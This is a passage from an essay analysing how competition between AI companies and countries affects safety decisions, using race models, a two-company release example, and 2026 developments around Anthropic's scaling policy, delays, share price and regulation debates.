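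Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

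The table applies their formulas to the case where µ = 1, in which a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would from the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

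More rivals and more enmity between them increase the danger. Knowing rivals' capabilities also increases it, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a team that is far enough ahead can be completely safe without losing its lead.

A binding rule would help every team. If a regulator required complete safety from two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5.

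Armstrong and colleagues leave customers, courts and voters out of their model. They assume a single finish line and a prize so large that teams care about little else. But in 2026 the leading companies release new AI models every few weeks or months, and a company in second place still has plenty of customers.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) includes some of the missing influences. Companies invest in safety because customers prefer safe products, courts can make them pay for harm, and regulators require it. Competition weakens these incentives but doesn't remove them. Drug companies also race to be first, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't skimp on safety is that regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of failures.

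They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admit that it may not, because a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer rules. To study a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider implausible. So their work explains how competition could push safety below the level that companies themselves would choose, but it does not imply that public demand has no effect.

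### Two companies and six weeks

Suppose companies A and B each have a model ready for release. If A waits six weeks to run more tests, it loses 8 units of sales but gains 3 from customers who prefer a company that tests for longer. It also avoids a 2 percent risk of an incident that would cost it 100, an expected saving of 2. The benefits of waiting total 5, which is less than the 8 in lost sales, so A releases without waiting, and B makes the same calculation and releases too.

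If a law makes both companies wait, A's lost sales fall from 8 to 1, because most of the customers it feared losing would have gone to B, which now has nothing new to sell them either. Careful customers may no longer have a reason to prefer one company to the other, in which case the gain of 3 disappears. Waiting is still better for A, because avoiding the incident is worth 2 and the lost sales are only 1.

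| | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0 | 0 |
| A waits, B releases | −3 | +4 |
| Both wait | +1 | +1 |

B gets 4 in the middle row because it gains 7 units of sales from A and loses 3 to A when careful customers switch. If A has promised to wait, B does better by releasing (4) than by keeping a similar promise (1), so a private agreement to wait would be fragile.

Public demand can change any of the numbers in A's original calculation. If customers cared more, the gain of 3 could rise, but it would have to exceed 6 before A waited alone, and the ChatGPT boycott suggests that few customers switch over such issues for long. If courts and legislators reacted more harshly to an accident, the cost of 100 could rise, but it would have to exceed 250. A law that covers both companies changes the largest term, the 8, and neither company then decides for itself whether to wait.

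Public pressure can also bring A closer to waiting before it changes A's behavior. If careful customers became worth 5 instead of 3, A would still release on time, and an observer would conclude that the public did not matter. But one more alarming incident might then be enough to make A wait.

The law would also reduce sales of new models more than a delay by one company would. When only A waits, the two companies together sell 1 unit less, because B makes up the rest of A's lost sales, but when both wait, they sell 2 units less. Competition therefore keeps adoption higher, both by discouraging companies from waiting and by letting rivals serve the customers of any company that does.

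### What companies promise

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a safety promise because of competition. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this policy with one that omitted the commitment (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Large majorities of Americans wanted safety rules at the time, so this is what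 we would expect if competition cancels the effect of public caution.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force in December 2026, describes a collective-action problem in which careful developers pause and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Its commitments now depend on what its rivals do.

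| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in "highly capable" models | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

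The first commitment resembles a result from Armstrong and colleagues, who found that a leader that can see its rivals can be safe in proportion to its lead. None of the three commitments requires a delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is the case that most worries people who fear competition.

"Highly capable" means, roughly, that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has seen from current ones (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The commitments may therefore soon matter. But Anthropic would find it hard to show a clear lead, because its American rivals are usually only a few months behind or ahead.

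A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes an initially negative reaction, but points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose.

Anthropic then delayed training in November during a close race, when its policy does not require a delay. Dropping the promise did not stop the company from waiting, but it removed a standard outsiders could have held the company to if its executives had decided to go ahead.

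Other developers have addressed competition more directly in their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI has since introduced stricter release requirements, so these texts are better evidence of the companies' plans for competition in 2025 than of their current rules.

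Clauses like these can let the least careful developer influence everyone's standards. Public pressure on the most careful company, which is often the easiest to embarrass, may then achieve little.

### The race with China

Rivalry between countries is harder to solve with a law, because Congress cannot regulate laboratories in China. Amodei cites this rivalry as one reason he opposes a complete halt, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of a lead that size. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's training delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it would use up less than 2 percent.

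Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei favours one of these, export controls, alongside coordination with China on safety.

The China argument also applies more to building models than to selling them. A rule that made a company test a model before release would not stop its own researchers from using the model, and could let the armed forces use it too. The company would lose revenue during the wait, but the country would lose little of its technical lead. A rule that delayed training or internal use would reduce that lead more, but most poll respondents who want testing before release are asking for the first kind of rule.

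Voters seem unconvinced that the country has to hurry. TIME reported a June 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 50 percent wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23 percent wanted to build such systems as fast as possible to get decisively ahead of China. The institute favours regulation, and the poll is old, but the later Fox News and Gallup surveys point the same way.

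Officials have not always put speed first either, and rivalry with China can delay a model's release as well as hasten it. The Trump administration often cites China when it opposes regulation, yet it restricted both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It tightened oversight partly because it feared that foreign militaries would misuse American models.

A slowdown in both countries would remove the objection, but each side would have to trust or check the other. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in China, describes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic for leading laboratories in several countries to slow or pause together, with verification. It casts doubt on the proposal because a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre while claiming to have stopped. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI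 incidents, according to Amodei. A hotline may build some trust, but it does not oblige anyone to slow down.

### Has caution been costly?

If competition completely cancelled caution, companies would delay only when they lost nothing by it. The delays of late 2026 do not fit that prediction well. OpenAI gave up a flagship launch, and Anthropic postponed a training run when only a few months separated the leading companies. Anthropic also moved experienced engineers it cannot easily replace. Nolan reports that dozens of technical employees had gone to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following from the teams that build its models.

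Earlier decisions were costly too. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, the computer scientist Bau (2026) contrasts Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019. He thinks OpenAI had nothing at stake, whereas Anthropic gave up revenue from a model that customers badly wanted. He also expected Wall Street and the national security establishment to press for a quick end to the restraint. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over its limits on military use, the company said in its legal challenge that it would lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, though as the plaintiff it had reason to emphasise its losses.

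Competition still seems to shorten these delays. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any company may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. That is about four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying by itself. Part of the difference may be that the shorter period is an experiment, but we would also expect a company to accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too, as in the two-company example.

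### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 percent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delays. That was well above the $83 at which the company had first sold them. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) mentions analysts who thought the safety measures had increased confidence in the company.

There are several other explanations. The shares had fallen below $83 the week before, so bargain hunters were probably buying. Technology shares generally rose that day, with the Nasdaq index up 1.45 percent and Alphabet up 7.4 percent. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in advanced encryption, which investors may have taken as a sign of how capable its models were.

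The timing does not fit the essay especially well either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the shares had already risen about 11 percent on the Friday before. On the Monday they opened about 7 percent higher, according to Nolan, so more than half of the day's gain came after investors had time to react to the news. That Monday was only the seventh day of trading in Anthropic's shares, and seven days are too few to know how much the shares move on an ordinary day.

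At most, we can conclude that the good news that day outweighed any loss investors expected from the delay. That is some evidence against the claim that markets force companies to hurry. But investors may have been calm because they thought, like Lifland, that the delay would barely slow the company. They may also have hoped that Amodei's proposed law would slow its competitors.

### The race to the top

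Amodei accepts that commercial competition can lead companies to cut corners, but he thinks it can also make them more careful, because they copy practices that recruits and customers reward. He calls this a "race to the top". In the two-company example, this would raise A's gain from careful customers above 3 and add the value of the recruits it attracts.

The history of safety policies gives him some support. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and companies made similar pledges at a second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. The other companies may have been responding to governments as much as to Anthropic. Anthropic can also imitate its competitors, since by early 2026 it had made its promises depend on their behaviour,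 as OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

Under its current policy, Anthropic will try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so. This suggests that the race to the top may spread inexpensive precautions but probably not long delays.

Amodei acknowledges that a company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards if it leads, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low to justify this. He adds that Anthropic does not need to lead, because by Amodei's own account a company in second place can also set an example.

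*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety. Calvin pointed to Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, the loss of the pause commitment, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with choices that had cost the company money, including its strict filters on biology, the delay of Mythos and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He admitted that Anthropic could have handled some of the things Calvin listed better. The two lists are compatible, because a company can give up a good deal of revenue for safety and still advance the frontier as fast as anyone.

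In November, the day before Anthropic's stock-market launch, the critics published a statement led by the Center for AI Safety. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The Next Web reported that the signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February policy change. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do instead.

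The statement is a practical problem for the race to the top, because if the company with the best reputation for safety attracts the fiercest criticism, others may decide that such a reputation is not worth the expense. But Anthropic announced its delays less than two weeks after the statement, so criticism may also keep a company that relies on its reputation for safety from lowering its standards.

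### Why companies ask for rules

The two-company example shows why a firm that releases on schedule might sincerely ask for a law that would stop it from doing so. With no rule, A's best choice leaves it with 0, while a rule that also binds B leaves it with 1. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators' help. Companies have another reason to want the government to set the schedule, because a private agreement to delay products might break antitrust law, which forbids many kinds of collusion between competitors.

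Sceptics suspect regulatory capture, in which the companies that a regulator oversees come to control it or shape its rules for their own benefit. Large companies can benefit from costly rules because they can spread the expense over more sales. If an outside review cost $10 million per model, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of that revenue on each review, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20 percent.

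Fudan University collects several versions of the charge against Anthropic's June proposal. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that Anthropic wanted the government to protect its position from cheaper open-source models. The analyst Holger Mueller wondered whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or slow its competitors while it caught up. Sam Altman had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before it published the proposal, and it released Fable 5 five days afterwards. The timing looked bad, although all three men have their own interests or opinions to defend.

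Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which suggests that safety rules don't mainly protect large companies. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms from some requirements, as California did in SB 53. A limit on how fast AI may improve itself would mostly restrict the leading companies, since they are the ones close to building AI that can do this.

The charge is more convincing when a company helps to write the details. In October 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Mowshowitz objected that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. A weak national rule of that kind would bind every company equally without making any of them wait, and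 it could prevent states from passing a stronger one. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. In 2025 he had fought a ban on state AI laws, so the criticism may have brought the company back to its earlier position.
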